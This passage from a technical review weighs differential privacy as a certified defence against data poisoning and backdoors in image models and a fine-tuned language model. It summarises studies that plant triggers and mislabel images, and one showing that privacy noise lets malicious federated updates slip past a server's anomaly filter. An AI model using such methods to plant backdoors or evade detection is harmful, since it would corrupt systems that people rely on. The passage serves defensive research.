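A Gaussian approximation gives a rough estimate of how many changes such a run can certify. For CIFAR-10, each added or removed image contributes a mu of about 0.05. If 100 trained models all agree on a prediction, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that at least 97 percent of all models trained this way would make it, which certifies a little under 40 changes. If 1,000 models all agree, the number of certified changes rises to about 55, or roughly one training image in a thousand. Allowing the attacker to also shift the test image by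 one standard deviation of its noise lowers that number only to a little over 50, provided the models still agree on the noisy image.

Saxena and colleagues compare DP-SGD with deep partition aggregation, which splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote. One planted example can change only one vote, so with 100 parts a unanimous prediction survives 49 changes. Choosing one of the 100 parts at random and publishing that part satisfies (0, 0.01)-DP. This is a version of the record-publishing program and is useless for privacy. But because epsilon is zero, the delta for k changes is only k × 0.01, which is small enough for a useful certificate against poisoning. Good protection against poisoning therefore does not imply good privacy.

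*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) adds noise to the training data rather than the gradients. Each model trains on a random sample of the examples, with noise on their features and labels. The certificate can set separate limits on the number of changed examples and the size of each change, which helps if the attacker can alter images only slightly. The framework can use Rényi divergences, which are easy to combine, or the divergences behind the privacy profile, which give the tightest certificates.

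### What a certificate costs

Certified groups are small compared with the attacks that researchers test. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) put a trigger on half the images of one class and changed their labels in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* In CIFAR-10, that is 2,500 altered images, or 5,000 additions and removals. Saxena and colleagues would need about 90 times as much noise to certify protection against this attack with the same 1,000 unanimous models.

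More noise lowers accuracy. With a 99 percent share of the vote, schedule B certifies one planted image. The noisiest of De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 schedules, with a mu of 0.25, certifies nine, and its accuracy is about 25 percentage points lower. Pretraining reduces this loss, but the certificate does not cover poisoned examples in the pretraining data.

The certificate also applies to the vote, which takes a lot of computation to produce. A hospital that publishes one model gets only a limit on the probability of a bad outcome. If it publishes 100 models trained on the same patients, each patient's total mu is ten times that of one model.

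### Does DP-SGD resist more than it certifies?

Defenders of DP-SGD reply that certificates assume a perfect attack, in which every planted gradient has full length and points in the same direction throughout training. Real attacks are often much weaker. Ma and colleagues attacked models protected by noise in the training objective or in the finished parameters. The attacks succeeded with enough poisoned examples but had less effect than the theoretical limit allows, so the protection seemed stronger than the theory predicted.

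Hong and colleagues (2020) found, in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, that poisoned examples produce much larger gradients than clean ones and that these gradients point in different directions. Clipping limits their length and noise partly hides their direction, which may explain why DP-SGD weakened attacks that use a single poisoned example and made attacks that use several harder. DP-SGD failed against one strong attack on overall accuracy, but they consider that attack unrealistic.

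Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, fine-tuned a language model with three billion parameters to classify text from a standard sentiment dataset and planted a trigger in some of the training examples. DP-SGD with epsilon = 1 suppressed the backdoor when few examples were poisoned, but it lowered accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points.

It is less clear that the privacy guarantee explains the resistance to poisoning. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) reports that existing poisoning attacks did poorly even against training with clipping and no noise, which has no formal guarantee. To audit privacy with planted examples, the paper also introduces an attack that works better against clipping and is much more effective against DP-SGD, so some of the apparent resistance was due to weaknesses in the older attacks.

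Razmi and colleagues found a similar ambiguity. Without private training, their backdoor worked on 98.1 percent of triggered CIFAR-10 images, and the model classified 91.2 percent of clean images correctly. Adding noise with DP-SGD reduced both figures together, at rates that depended on the optimiser. They also tested PATE, in which many models trained on separate parts of the data vote on labels for a final model. They say much of PATE's resistance to the backdoor comes from splitting the data, which also protects deep partition aggregation.

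Noise can even help an attacker get past other defences. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the assumption that differential privacy makes federated learning more robust to backdoors. A server can reject updates that look unusual, but privacy noise makes honest updates look unusual too, so malicious ones are harder to spot.
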